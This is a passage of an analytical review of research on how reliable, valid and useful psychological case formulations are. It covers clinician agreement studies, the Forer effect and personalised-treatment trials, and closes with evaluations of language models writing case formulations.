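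The newest review has the same problem. Spencer's thesis is about therapy for psychosis, but her review covers 32 studies from across mental health, only two of them on psychosis. Reliability again ranged from almost zero to perfect. She concludes that "atheoretical" formulations, which sort a case under headings such as predisposing and perpetuating factors without committing to a school of therapy, were the most reliable, but only three studies used them. In one, clinicians matched an expert benchmark 22% of the time. In another, two clinicians agreed 60.5% of the time on the two cases checked. The high coefficients come from the third, where raters divided finished formulations into separate ideas and coded them. None of these studies shows that two clinicians using such headings would write similar accounts of the same patient.

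Spencer also found cognitive formulations more reliable than psychodynamic ones, whereas the earlier review ranked them the other way round. Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because the figures depend so much on pooling, on supplied categories and on whose agreement was measured.

She takes the higher figures for larger panels as support for supervision and team formulation. This is partly right, because a service that averaged several independent opinions would get a steadier answer. But the formula assumes that clinicians' errors are unrelated, which is no longer true when colleagues in a meeting hear one another's views before settling on their own.

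### The Oslo study of matched and mismatched pairs

Sørbye and colleagues tested more directly whether clinicians' accounts of the same person resemble each other. They used material from a Norwegian trial of psychodynamic therapy with 100 patients, most of whom had depression, anxiety, personality disorders or trouble in relationships. One clinician interviewed each patient. At least two others, and usually three or more, listened to the recording and each independently wrote a formulation in plain language. These are the 425 formulations, about four per patient, whose completeness was discussed in the last section.

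Six raters then scored pairs of formulations without knowing whether a pair was matched (both about the same patient) or mismatched (about two different patients). A score of 1 meant that no phrase in one formulation had the same meaning as a phrase in the other, 4 meant that about half the phrases were similar, and 7 meant complete or nearly complete agreement. All six rated 30 matched and 30 mismatched pairs of whole formulations. The four experienced clinicians among them also rated 100 matched and 100 mismatched pairs of extracts, once for predisposing events and once for the inferred mechanism.

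| Text compared | Same patient | Different patients | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole formulation | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 (2.1 to 3.2) |
| Predisposing events | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 (2.5 to 3.2) |
| Inferred mechanism | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.5) |

The mismatched column is what makes the design valuable. Psychological descriptions can be so general that they suit nearly everyone, and two clinicians who each wrote "fears rejection and finds it hard to express anger" about every patient would agree perfectly. Such formulations would score as high for different patients as for the same patient. These did not, and every rater scored the matched pairs significantly higher. The formulations therefore contained information specific to the person. (The same comparison can be run on AI user models, as a later section does.)

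However, the matched scores are only moderate. A score of 4.6 means that two experienced clinicians who had heard the same interview shared only a little more than half of what they wrote. The average was just below the halfway point for the mechanism, the part meant to explain the patient's problems.

Even 3.9 may overstate how far the clinicians agreed on explanations. The raters gave 5.75 to the two "mechanism" extracts for the indecisive patient with the authoritarian father. The second extract, like the one described earlier, is mostly history that any attentive listener would have noted. The second clinician's boldest inference, the "aggression impairment", is in the full formulation but not in the extract the raters compared. Sørbye and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mechanisms in the study summarized current problems with fairly little inference.

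Recognition could have raised the scores as well. The raters were told to disregard descriptive details, but it is hard to ignore that one patient has teenage children and the other has never married. Two of the six raters had also written some of the formulations. Each of these two gave matched mechanisms an average of 4.3, while the two experienced outsiders gave 3.6 and 3.5. The two who had written formulations may have recognised some of the patients, or may just have been more alert to similarities in a style they shared.

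The study's main reliability figure, an ICC of .82 for whole formulations, again measures how far the raters agreed on the similarity of the pairs. It is high partly because half the pairs came from different patients, and an ICC rises when the items being rated differ widely.

Perry, Augusto and Cooper used a stricter comparison in 1989. Some of their mismatched pairs came from patients of the same sex with the same diagnosis, so if clinicians had only described a typical borderline patient, these pairs would have been about as alike as the matched ones. Matched formulations averaged 4.4 on a similar seven-point scale and scored higher than these closer mismatches. The study had only 20 patients, but it makes it less likely that the Oslo result is due only to clinicians recognising diagnoses.

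Caston and Martin (1993) asked how much clinicians could get right about a patient without knowing her. Four psychoanalysts read transcripts of her first five sessions and rated a set of statements about her. Four others rated the same statements without reading the transcripts. In four of the five areas, the readers agreed with one another more closely (correlations of .61 to .96) than with the non-readers (.08 to .77). In the fifth area, the patient's inferred wishes, correlations ranged from .02 to .91 among the readers and from .31 to .87 between readers and non-readers. So on her wishes, the area furthest from anything she had said, the readers did not clearly agree with one another more than with colleagues relying on a stereotype.

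No comparison of this kind can show that a formulation is true. All the Oslo clinicians heard the same recording, so if the interviewer failed to ask about drinking, every formulation would omit it and the pairs would look more alike. The clinicians had also worked together for years, and clinicians from different services might agree less. In ordinary practice, two clinicians would each conduct their own interview and hear partly different stories, so agreement is probably lower than in nearly all the experiments described here.

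### Training, experience and the passage of time

Kuyken and colleagues found that more experienced and accredited practitioners wrote more reliable and better formulations. In Dudley and colleagues' psychosis study, staff with more years of clinical work came closer to the benchmark, and those who had treated more cases with cognitive therapy did better on the inferential parts. But Persons and Bertagnolli found that clinicians with doctorates did better only at the easier task of identifying overt problems. Neither training nor experience predicted how well a clinician agreed with others about beliefs.

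Experience may teach clinicians to formulate as the experts in their school do, which would reconcile these results. It would bring them closer to a benchmark by Judith Beck whether or not Beck is right about Anna. The effect isn't uniform, though, as Flinn and colleagues note that unqualified students were more likely than accredited practitioners to give Anna the core belief "I'm unlovable", which was in the benchmark.

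The evidence that training improves agreement is weaker than the usual advice implies. Flinn and colleagues suggest that it does, but one of their comparisons is between a study with training and a study without it, and the two also differed in patients, theory and task. Spencer found no general association between training and agreement across her 32 studies. Kendjelic and Eells (2007) randomly assigned clinicians to training, and the trained group wrote fuller formulations and more often included a mechanism. Fuller formulations don't guarantee agreement, because two clinicians can each include a mechanism without choosing the same one.

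A tightly specified method may matter more than seniority. In a study by Critchfield and colleagues (2015), undergraduates with about four weeks' training formulated the cases of 20 psychiatric inpatients from video. They used a template to record which important figures in the patient's life were connected to which symptoms, and how. Kappas for these elements ranged from .64 to .82, compared with .75 to .90 for graduate trainees with months of preparation. Perry and colleagues had their clinicians list the evidence for every assertion, and Flinn and colleagues think this may have limited the mental shortcuts that make clinicians disagree. Unfortunately, nobody seems to have tested that requirement on its own. It would be easy to adopt, and useful even if it did not improve agreement.

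Far less is known about whether clinicians agree with themselves later. Collins and Messer ran the one test that Flinn and colleagues could find. A panel formulated two depressed patients' cases by selecting statements about their goals, the obstacles to those goals, and the tests and insights that might help in therapy. Three months later the panel did it again. Depending on the component, its members kept between 85% and 97% of the statements for one patient and between 90% and 96% for the other. (Spencer counts a second study, but there the repeated ratings came from patients.)

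The panel received no new information in those three months, so stability was the right result. Nobody tested whether the panel would have revised the formulation if the patient had changed or new facts had contradicted it.

### Can several formulations of one case be right?

Gillian Butler holds that there is no single correct formulation, so she would expect low agreement. She describes formulations as "a way of making theory-based guesses", which may differ and still be equally valuable. On this view, Seitz's six analysts did not need to agree, and a researcher who scores their differences as error has misunderstood what they were doing.

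Kuyken has argued that two practitioners who apply the same theory and framework to the same case ought to produce similar formulations. If they don't, it is hard to see what the theory contributed. Flinn and colleagues worry that, because a formulation directs treatment, patients with the same difficulties will be treated for different things when clinicians disagree, depending on whom they see.

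Butler's argument covers differences of emphasis well. One psychologist might write mainly about Marta's late-night rehearsing and another about her letting a colleague take the questions, and both could be right. When formulations contradict each other, as when one psychologist blames a fear of contempt and the other blames boredom with the job, the argument applies only in the sense that both guesses were reasonable before anyone checked.

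The published figures mostly don't separate omissions from contradictions. On the Oslo scale, two clinicians who described the patient's father alike could score 4 either because one left out the mother or because they contradicted each other about her. The scoring instructions treat "different or missing" as the same thing. The two accounts of the indecisive patient differ in both ways. Only one mentions the eye haemorrhage, and they seem to conflict over how secure the childhood was. A study that counted contradictions separately would show how much of the disagreement comes from clinicians each being partly right, like Seitz's analysts, and how much comes from someone being wrong.

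Sørbye and colleagues suggest asking patients whether they agree with the formulation, and they think patients' agreement might matter even more than agreement between clinicians. The patient is plainly the best judge of some claims, such as whether she dreaded those family dinners. But Flinn and colleagues point out that some patients will go along with any credible account. Marta, who expects contempt for her mistakes, may not tell her psychologist that his formulation is wrong.

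## Do sound formulations predict anything or improve treatment?

Clinicians can agree about a patient because they share a mistake. In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test that many clinicians used, in which a patient draws a person. The clinicians they asked tended to report the same links between drawings and symptoms, for example that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, although research had not confirmed such links. The Chapmans then showed drawings to students with no clinical training, pairing each drawing with symptoms at random. The students "noticed" many of the same links. The clinicians probably agreed because almost anyone associates eyes with suspicion, but their agreement would still have raised their scores in a reliability study.

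The patient's own agreement is not a safe check either, because people also accept descriptions of themselves that nobody wrote about them.

### The Forer effect

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment with 39 students in his introductory class. They filled in a questionnaire about their interests, and a week later each received a personality sketch with their name on it. On a scale of 0 to 5, they rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 on average. Every student had received the same sketch, which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One of its 13 statements was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you."

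Psychologists call this tendency to accept a general description as specific to oneself the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. In a 1985 review, Dickson and Kelly concluded that people accept such descriptions more readily when the descriptions are flattering and when people believe they were written for them. A formulation is seldom flattering, but it meets the second condition because the patient always knows that it is about her.

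A patient's agreement with a claim about her is weaker evidence for it the more often she would also accept a false claim. Suppose Marta's psychologist thinks a claim about Marta is as likely to be true as false, and patients accept 90% of true claims. If they also accept 80% of false ones, Marta's agreement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). If they accept just 20% of false ones, her agreement raises it to 82%. If patients accept 80% of false claims, her disagreement would be stronger evidence than her agreement, because it would lower the probability from 50% to 33% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2)).

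Specific claims are less prone to this problem. Most people would agree that they worry about what others think of them, but far fewer would agree that they let a colleague take the questions after a presentation. A psychologist could also show Marta her own formulation alongside four written about other patients with panic attacks, and ask which is hers. This would adapt the Oslo comparison of matched and mismatched accounts by making the patient the judge. If she can't pick out her own, her agreement with it is little evidence that it is accurate.

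User models can contain Forer statements too. ChatGPT noted that Simon Willison expects practical content underneath the playful tone. That would fit many people who ask an assistant for help, so if he agreed with it, that would be weak evidence that the system had learned anything about him.

Researchers are only beginning to test how readily people believe AI descriptions of themselves. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Eunhae Lee and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, presented as coming from AI, astrology or personality psychology. Those who believed the astrological predictions were also more likely to believe the AI ones. But the experiment examined trust in a source, and it leaves open whether a language model's fluent profile is harder to reject than Forer's sketch. An experimenter could test this by giving some users a profile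 that the model wrote about someone else.

### Testing a formulation against one person's days

A formulation is valid to the extent that its claims about the person are true. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the clinician has to predict what else should happen if the formulation is right and check whether it does.

Gregory Mumma, a psychologist at Texas Tech University, has developed ways to test a formulation for a single patient. The clinician turns the beliefs in the formulation into short statements, and the patient rates the statements and her distress every day. *How valid is your case formulation?* (Mumma and Fluck, 2016) illustrates the method with an adult who had generalised anxiety and recurrent depression and completed 28 end-of-day questionnaires. The clinician can check whether statements about different beliefs measure different things, and whether each belief rises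 and falls with the kind of distress the formulation links it to. Most of the statistics are simple enough to calculate with a prepared worksheet.

Applying the method to Marta would require separating her fear of contempt from the effect of the client meetings themselves. Suppose she is anxious on every day with a meeting and calm on all the others. Her ratings of "they will despise me" might follow the same pattern, but they would not improve on predictions made from her diary alone. To justify including the belief in the formulation, the meetings where she most expects contempt should also be the ones that make her most anxious. Psychologists call this extra predictive power incremental validity.

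Mumma and Mooney (2007), in *Incremental Validity of Cognitions in a Clinical Case Formulation*, ran such a test on one patient. The clinician had proposed 43 questionnaire items to measure four groups of beliefs. Six failed because they did not vary together with the other items in their group, and a seventh because its ratings were too lopsided. The analysis used the remaining 36 items, along with daily ratings of situations that might trigger distress, to predict six kinds of distress. Adding the beliefs improved the prediction much more for some kinds than for others, so treating the patient's thoughts might help with only some of what troubled her.

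The test could also show what the clinician had missed. The formulation linked each of six kinds of distress to particular groups of beliefs. For one kind, a mixture of anxious and depressed feelings, the groups the clinician had chosen explained 25% of the daily variation, while all four groups together explained 39%. For the other five, adding the missing groups made no significant difference. This result is more precise than a quality score because it identifies which part of the formulation needs revising.

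The same approach can be used when clinicians disagree, so the choice between formulations need not depend on seniority or a vote among colleagues. In *Comparing the Validity of Alternative Cognitive Case Formulations* (2007), Mumma and Mooney used one person's daily ratings to compare two formulations of that person, produced independently, with different beliefs and different links to distress.

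With 28 days of ratings, a correlation must reach about .37 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and must be higher if a bad mood carries over from one day to the next. The patient also rates her beliefs and her distress at the same time, so a miserable evening may raise both ratings. Mumma and Mooney acknowledge that their data are weak evidence that the beliefs came before the distress. Marta's psychologist would learn more about causes by changing something, such as having Marta give a presentation without the late rehearsal.

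Even so, a weak test is better than none, and most formulations are probably never tested. *Person‐specific validation and testing of functional relations in cognitive‐behavioural case formulation* notes that methods for testing a formulation's hypotheses in a particular case are not widely known or used. Clinicians who tailor treatment to a complex case are therefore likely relying on a formulation of uncertain validity.

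Challoner and Papayianni (2018), in *Evaluating the Role of Formulation in Counselling Psychology*, are uneasy about calling a formulation accurate, because counselling psychology puts the client's subjective experience first. They ask whether usefulness would be a better standard. A claim that a formulation is useful also needs evidence.

### Treatment utility

Hayes, Nelson and Jarrett gave the usefulness standard its usual form in 1987. An assessment has treatment utility if making it, or acting on it, improves the outcome of treatment. An assessment can be valid without having treatment utility. Marta's formulation might be right in every detail and still lead to the treatment anyone with panic attacks would have received. A false formulation might help her by giving her hope.

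The same three psychologists, with McKnight, had already published a study of nine depressed women in 1984. Some of the women had poor social skills, some had irrational thoughts and some had both. Each received both social skills training and cognitive therapy. Those with poor social skills improved more with the skills training, and those with irrational thoughts improved more with the cognitive therapy. Identifying a woman's problems therefore helped predict which treatment would work better for her, although the sample was very small.

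In 1992, Schulte and colleagues published a much larger trial of 120 patients with phobias. One group received standard exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. Each patient in the second group received a treatment plan based on an analysis of their own problem, and each patient in the third received a plan drawn up for someone in the second. The standard treatment did best, and patients treated on their own plan did no better than those treated on a stranger's, although they should have if the individual analysis mattered.

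In *Tailor-made and standardized therapy*, Schulte (1996) went on to challenge behaviour therapists' common assumption that each patient needs a treatment based on an individual problem analysis. He pointed out that in medicine the diagnosis mostly determines the treatment. His case is strong for phobias, because exposure works for most people who have them, and a therapist who plans something else gives up a good treatment for an uncertain one. The trial provides less evidence about patients with several problems at once, or about problems with no comparably good standard treatment.

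By contrast, a Swedish trial of bulimia found some benefit from individualising treatment. Ghaderi (2006), in *Does individualization matter?*, randomly assigned 50 patients to cognitive behavioural therapy that either followed a manual or was guided by an analysis of what kept each patient's problem going. Both groups improved and did not differ significantly on most measures, but the individualised group did better on abstinence from binge eating, concerns about eating and dissatisfaction with body shape. Eight of the ten patients who did not respond had received the manual-based treatment.

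With 50 patients, that split is suggestive at most. The individualised treatment was also broader, since therapists could work on problems that the manual left out, and this might have helped even if nobody had analysed the individual patient. Schulte's third group, who received a varied treatment that hadn't been planned for them, controlled for something like this, but Ghaderi's trial had no such group.

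### Personalised treatment across trials

Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham (2023), in *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions*, searched for every randomised trial that tested personalisation itself. They found 17, with 7,617 patients. Fourteen compared personalised with standard treatment. Eight of these favoured personalised treatment, five found no significant difference and one, Schulte's, favoured standard treatment. Four of the eight favourable trials give weaker support, because three found an advantage only among some patients and the fourth found it on only one of three main outcomes.

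Nine trials reported enough data to combine. The table gives the results as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes in standard deviations. A positive *d* means the personalised treatment group did better.

| Trials combined | Number | *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.39) |
| Without those at high risk of bias | 7 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |
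| Matching types of patient to existing treatments | 5 | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.19) |
| Tailoring the contents of treatment to the individual | 4 | 0.37 (0.01 to 0.74) |
| Choosing between whole therapies by informal judgement | 2 | 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.21) |

The second row gives the safer estimate, which is small. At a *d* of 0.14, a randomly chosen patient from the personalised group would do better than one from the standard group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Nye and colleagues argue that this still matters across a whole health service. They convert it into one additional good outcome for every 12.7 patients treated, which they report as 127 per 1,000 patients. But 1,000 divided by 12.7 is 79, which is still worthwhile if personalising treatment is cheap. Another meta-analysis, of trials with adolescents, found nearly the same overall effect, 0.21.

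Part of the advantage may come from patients' expectations. Patients who believe that a treatment was designed for them may feel better for that reason, a phenomenon related to the Forer effect. In many of the trials, patients rated their own recovery and knew whether their treatment was the "personalised" one. Blinding can prevent this effect, and some researchers blinded patients by not telling them which therapists were giving matched treatment.

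These figures are also weak evidence about case formulation, because therapists used a case conceptualisation to tailor treatment in only two of the 17 trials. The others used such things as additional diagnoses, questionnaire scores, a decision guide or a statistical model. None of the 17 was for an eating disorder, so Ghaderi's result is not included. The row for tailoring comes closest to what a formulation is for and has the largest effect, but results vary so widely across its four trials that the true average effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite large.

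The last row is the least encouraging for clinicians who rely on their own judgement. But in those two trials, unlike the rest, clinicians chose informally and chose between whole therapies. Nye and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these differences explains the poor result.

Personalisation can work without a clinician's explanation. *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care* describes a Swedish primary care trial of internet treatment for anxiety. Patients who chose their own modules and type of therapist support improved more than those who followed a standard course. They may have known what they needed, or the choice itself may have helped.

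### Do better formulations go with better outcomes?

Another approach is to compare therapists who formulate well with those who formulate badly, without changing the treatment. *Therapist competence in case conceptualization and outcome in CBT for depression* (2020) reports on 28 adults and 225 recordings of their first ten sessions. Raters scored how competently the therapist used the formulation in each session. After adjustments for time and other influences on therapy, competence explained 40% of the within-patient variation and 19% of the between-patient variation associated with improvement in depression.

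These figures are large and fit what most clinicians believe, but they don't show that the formulation caused the improvement. A patient who is getting better may talk more openly and make connections herself, which makes her therapist look more skilful. Therapists who formulate well may also be better at the rest of therapy.

Spencer tried to estimate causal effects using data from a randomised trial of cognitive therapy for people with psychosis who were not taking antipsychotic drugs. She used statistical methods that estimate how patients who received a particular part of the therapy would have fared without it. She found tentative evidence that a longitudinal formulation, which traces the problem back through the person's earlier life, made treatment less effective if the therapist introduced it too early. More sessions were associated with better outcomes. The experts in her Delphi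 study had recommended concentrating on what keeps a problem going, but she found no evidence that this improved outcomes.

If the signal is real, the order in which a psychologist addresses a client's problems matters. Starting with Marta's father and the family dinners might work less well than starting with the rehearsing.

### Is formulation a core skill or an unproven one?

Formulation has become compulsory for many psychologists without much evidence that it predicts anything or improves treatment. Challoner and Papayianni note that the UK's professional regulator requires practitioner psychologists to use formulations in planning treatment and to revise them as new information emerges. *Case Conceptualization* gives the usual justification, that a diagnosis alone is not enough to guide treatment, but it doesn't follow that writing down an explanation provides the missing guidance.

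Defenders of formulation can fairly say that the trials haven't tested formulation as it is meant to be used. Persons and Tompkins (2020) describe formulation-driven therapy as a series of hypotheses that the therapist tests on a single patient during treatment. *Personalized, But How?*, a review of 29 studies of personalised treatment, found that most personalisation relied on information collected before treatment began, with little input from therapists or patients. A plan fixed in the first week leaves out the revision, which may provide most of the benefit. Comparison groups may also receive tailored treatment. In *The promise of personalized psychotherapy*, Kaiser (2025) reports experienced practitioners saying that therapists who follow a manual still skip and adapt parts of it to suit the patient. A trial may therefore be comparing two heavily tailored treatments, one tailored slightly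 more than the other.

A formulation could also help in ways that a symptom questionnaire wouldn't measure. In a pilot study by Berry and colleagues, which Challoner and Papayianni summarise, 30 psychiatric staff developed formulations of their patients with a clinical psychologist's help. Afterwards they blamed the patients less and felt more optimistic about treatment. This change may well lead staff to treat patients better, but the reported results cover staff attitudes, not patients' recovery.

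Sceptics reply that a practice can't keep claiming benefits that no trial can detect. Kaiser notes that therapies with and without a manual have similar results. If therapists personalise more when they have no manual, their personal judgement apparently adds little. He also cites a meta-analysis in which statistical methods were 13% more accurate than human judgement, and he warns that personalisation may not be worthwhile if it needs special training or a lot of staff time.

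The sceptics are right about the current evidence. It shows a small advantage for personalised treatment in general, but there is hardly any direct evidence about formulation. A trial would settle the matter if it repeated Schulte's design with patients who have several problems at once, had therapists test and revise each formulation during treatment, and gave some patients a plan made for someone else. Until someone runs that trial, a psychologist should probably start with the standard treatment if there is a good one for the patient's problem, and should test a formulation before departing from it.

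## How good are the case formulations that language models write?

Researchers have begun to score language models' case formulations much as they score clinicians'. Most of the models tested are now old. Those models usually got the facts of a case right and arranged them sensibly, but their explanations tended to be thin or to go beyond the evidence. Raters have also disagreed so much about quality that some of the scores mean very little.

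### Junior doctors and GPT-3.5 Turbo

In *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations*, Abbas, Fosker and colleagues (2026) asked 20 psychiatric trainees and other junior doctors in Leicestershire, England, to write one case formulation each. Each doctor worked from the psychiatric history and mental state examination of one of three invented patients, who had borderline personality disorder, bipolar disorder or obsessive–compulsive disorder. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, wrote three formulations of each case from the same material and instructions. A consultant psychiatrist scored all 29 formulations on the Integrated Case Formulation Scale without knowing the source of each.

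On a 36-point scale, the doctors scored 8.3 points higher than the model on average (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 11.6). Content accounted for 6.3 of those points. The other 2 came from integration, which was scored out of 12, and that difference was not statistically significant. But the study had only nine formulations from the model, so it could easily have missed a real difference in how well the doctors and the model connected the parts of a case.

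The gap on content may be easier to close. Because the scale gives points for coverage, a brief formulation scores lower even if everything in it is right. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the model's output was too condensed. On the borderline case, they found no significant difference. The doctors took 52 minutes on average, while the model took less than ten seconds.

The model's formulations were slightly more accurate than the doctors'. Two of the doctors' formulations contained details that were missing from the case history, one of them an extra medication, while none of the model's did. But this check covers only descriptive claims. In the formulation that Abbas and colleagues print, the model wrote that the bipolar patient, "Adam", had a critical and distant father, and that this led to low self-esteem and a lasting fear of negative evaluation. A reader can check the description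 of the father against the case history, but can't check whether he caused the low self-esteem, because Adam is fictional.

This is an early result from a weak model, and it rests on one rater, who also co-wrote the paper. Results from such small samples can also be unstable. For example, doctors taught this method of formulation scored 4.5 points lower than those who hadn't been, although earlier research had found that the teaching helped.

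### A family therapy expert and Claude

In *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, Yokotani (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 25 accounts of parenting stress that a psychologist had adapted from Japanese blogs. Claude formulated each case four times: with a basic prompt, with an instruction to personalise the text, with a summary of relevant research findings, and with both the instruction and the summary. The findings came from the titles and abstracts of 1,544 papers, mostly meta-analyses, on subjects such as parental depression and autism. A second psychologist, an expert in family therapy, formulated the same cases. A third rated all 125 formulations from 1 to 7 without knowing their source.

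| Writer | Characters | Consistency | Correctness | Completeness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, basic prompt | 885 | 5.36 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.76 |
| Claude, personalised | 1,002 | 5.72 | 5.16 | 5.28 | 5.32 |
| Claude, research findings | 1,040 | 5.64 | 5.96 | 6.12 | 5.48 |
| Claude, both additions | 1,219 | 5.80 | 6.00 | 5.92 | 5.56 |
| Human expert | 542 | 6.20 | 5.12 | 4.32 | 5.12 |

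The expert scored highest on consistency, but the lead was statistically significant only over Claude with the basic prompt and Claude with research findings alone. Claude scored significantly higher than the expert on correctness and completeness when it had research findings, whether or not it was also told to personalise.

The expert's texts were only about half as long as Claude's, which makes both results harder to interpret. A longer text has room for more points, so it tends to look more complete. As Yokotani acknowledges, the rater may also have recognised the short texts as human-written and scored them differently. But length can't explain all the differences in scores, because Claude's texts with research findings scored significantly higher on both correctness and completeness than its personalised ones, despite being only 4% longer.

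The research findings may have raised the scores while adding little about the client. One formulation, for the exhausted mother of an autistic boy, included the finding that autism is associated with restricted and repetitive behaviours. That would be equally correct in a formulation for any other parent of an autistic child. A rater who gives credit for it is rewarding the kind of general statement that Forer's students accepted.

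"Completeness" here also differs from the coverage that clinical scales measure. The rater separately recorded which of 18 components each formulation included. The 25 formulations that Claude wrote with research findings alone averaged 6.12 out of 7 for completeness, although none included a factor that perpetuated the problem and only two listed the client's problems. The expert's formulations included hardly more of either. The excerpts in the paper are addressed to the mother and include reassurance that asking for help was brave, so they resemble supportive letters more than explanations.

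The expert had also left things out on purpose, choosing what the client could absorb and sometimes withholding a diagnostic impression, so part of the gap in completeness was a clinical decision. Another expert might have decided differently, and another rater might have valued the decision more. The study can't show how much this matters, because the same expert and the same rater handled all 25 cases.

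### Causal diagrams

Some researchers have models draw the explanation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They can then count how many arrows two people's diagrams share.

*Investigating the Capability of Large Language Models to Identify Causal Relations* reports a test on 20 fictitious cases. It measures the overlap between two diagrams with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both diagrams divided by the number in either. If a model and a clinician each drew 12 connections and had 8 in common, the index would be 8 ÷ 16, or .50. The average overlap in the study was also .50 (95% confidence interval .42 to .58), compared with .11 between the model's diagrams and random sets of connections. The overlap exceeded .36, a benchmark set in advance, in 80% of cases.

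It is easy to do better than random arrows, since anyone who had read the case would avoid most of them. A second clinician's diagram of the same case would have been a more useful comparison. The model was also working from a written account, and if that account already stated or implied most of the causes, the task tested reading comprehension more than the ability to explain a case.

For *InsightFlow*, Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently draw a diagram for each of 46 intake session transcripts. Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, listed the factors in each transcript and then judged, pair by pair, whether one caused another. On a measure of structural similarity, the model's diagrams averaged .38 and .43 against those of the two clinicians, whose diagrams averaged .45 against each other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's output falls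 within the natural variation among clinicians.

The averages combine two sets of 23 transcripts with quite different results:

| Transcripts | Clinician and clinician | Model and each clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | .37 | .40 and .46 |
| Set 2 | .53 | .36 and .40 |

The model did as well as the clinicians only on the transcripts where the clinicians disagreed more with each other. Structural similarity is also an odd way to judge a formulation, because the diagrams of two patients with nothing in common could have the same shape. Gupta and colleagues also compared the wording of the factors, and the model's wording was fairly close to the clinicians' (.73 to .76, compared with .81 between clinicians). But they didn't test mismatched pairs, as the Oslo study did, so some of that similarity might appear between the formulations of any two people who are anxious and sleeping badly.

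The model's diagrams had too many arrows. For Marta, a clinician might draw a chain in which the promotion leads to late rehearsing and the rehearsing leads to exhaustion. Llama would often add a shortcut from the promotion to exhaustion, forming a triangle. Its diagrams averaged 1.06 of these triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two clinicians. Raters found the extra links plausible, but the clinicians had organised their diagrams around one or two central factors, which a therapist needs to choose where to start. Gupta and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the pair-by-pair method, so a different procedure might avoid them.

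Ong, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with a larger model in *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*. They used transcripts of 77 therapy sessions with six clients. Llama 3.1 70B picked out clinically relevant statements and grouped them into themes, such as fear of rejection, and three models then voted on the connections between themes. Llama found over 90% of the statements that human annotators had marked, and raters gave the themes between 2.15 and 2.25 out of 3 for relevance, novelty and usefulness. But Ong and colleagues describe the finished networks as dense and confusing, even if every connection in them is plausible.

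### Explanations that go beyond the evidence

In *AI meets psychology* (2025), Tan, Cervin and colleagues tested seven models on three published cases, of depression, social anxiety and burnout. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft and were the current versions in July 2024. Five clinical psychologists rated the answers from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "acceptable". The models' average ratings for case formulation ranged from 2.60 to 2.93, all below "acceptable".

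The psychologists' comments are more useful than the averages. They complained that the models' formulations listed biological, psychological and social factors without showing how these combined to produce the client's problems, and that they contained unsupported assumptions of trauma or attachment difficulties. They liked ChatGPT-4's description of its formulation as a "first step" that needed further assessment.

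A cautiously worded inference can still be poorly supported. In *Evaluating Strengths, Limitations, and Future Directions of ChatGPT in Psychological Analysis*, Buattini, Barjami and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 apply an Italian model of case formulation to interviews with ten people who reported no history of psychological disorder. ChatGPT phrased its conclusions as hypotheses and used the theory's vocabulary correctly. But it assigned one participant the theme of "unworthiness" based on behaviour such as asking a sibling for help with a bill. The theory ties unworthiness to shame, and the only emotions ChatGPT cited were frustration and nervousness. It also had trouble distinguishing emotional vulnerabilities from the strategies people use to cope with them.

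The instructions are partly responsible. Buattini and colleagues told ChatGPT to propose one of three themes for every participant, much as the Oslo clinicians had to supply a core conflict for every patient. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective*, went further and ended their prompt for a formulation with "Write more insightfully and at greater length". That instruction encourages a model to add inferences rather than leave gaps.

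Kim and colleagues studied ten people with recurring difficulties in their relationships. Each person answered 20 questions at length, 14 of which GPT-4 had written for that person, and GPT-4 then wrote a report. Seven professors of psychiatry typically judged the formulations "similar to the level I had inferred". But the professors had not written their own formulations, so each was comparing a finished text with an impression. Their counts of clear errors also varied widely, from 0.1 to 5 per report.

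The clients found the reports credible and insightful. Nobody showed them a report about someone else, so the Forer effect could account for much of their approval.

### Raters disagree most about insight

The ratings from Tan and colleagues' five psychologists had an ICC of .023 for a single rater. By the formula for pooled ratings, even the average of all five would have a reliability of only about .11. Reliability was probably low partly because the seven models wrote answers of similar quality, which left little real variation to detect, and partly because some psychologists were consistently harsher than others. The ratings can't show which model formulates best, and a more lenient panel might have passed all seven. The set included no human formulation, so we don't know what score a competent clinician would have got.

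Gupta and colleagues' raters agreed no better than chance on most criteria. In Ong and colleagues' study, kappa was .61 when raters chose which of three networks was clearest, but fell to .40 for the quality of the connections and .10 for insight into the client. Clinicians' agreement falls in much the same way when they formulate cases themselves.

Ratings may also depend on the rater's experience. In *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors* (2026), Dai, Han and Xu had GPT-4o formulate two cases from transcripts of the first three counselling sessions. Experienced supervisors rated the formulations on a five-point scale with a pass mark of 3. The averages were 3.42 for coherence, 3.25 for comprehensiveness, 3.00 for specificity and 2.92 for complexity. Dai and colleagues report that coherence was significantly above the pass mark (*p* = .01), but their test statistic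 of 1.82 corresponds to a *p* of about .10 with 12 ratings, so none of the four averages was clearly above the pass mark. The researchers had picked the best of every three outputs beforehand, and the supervisors saw only those.

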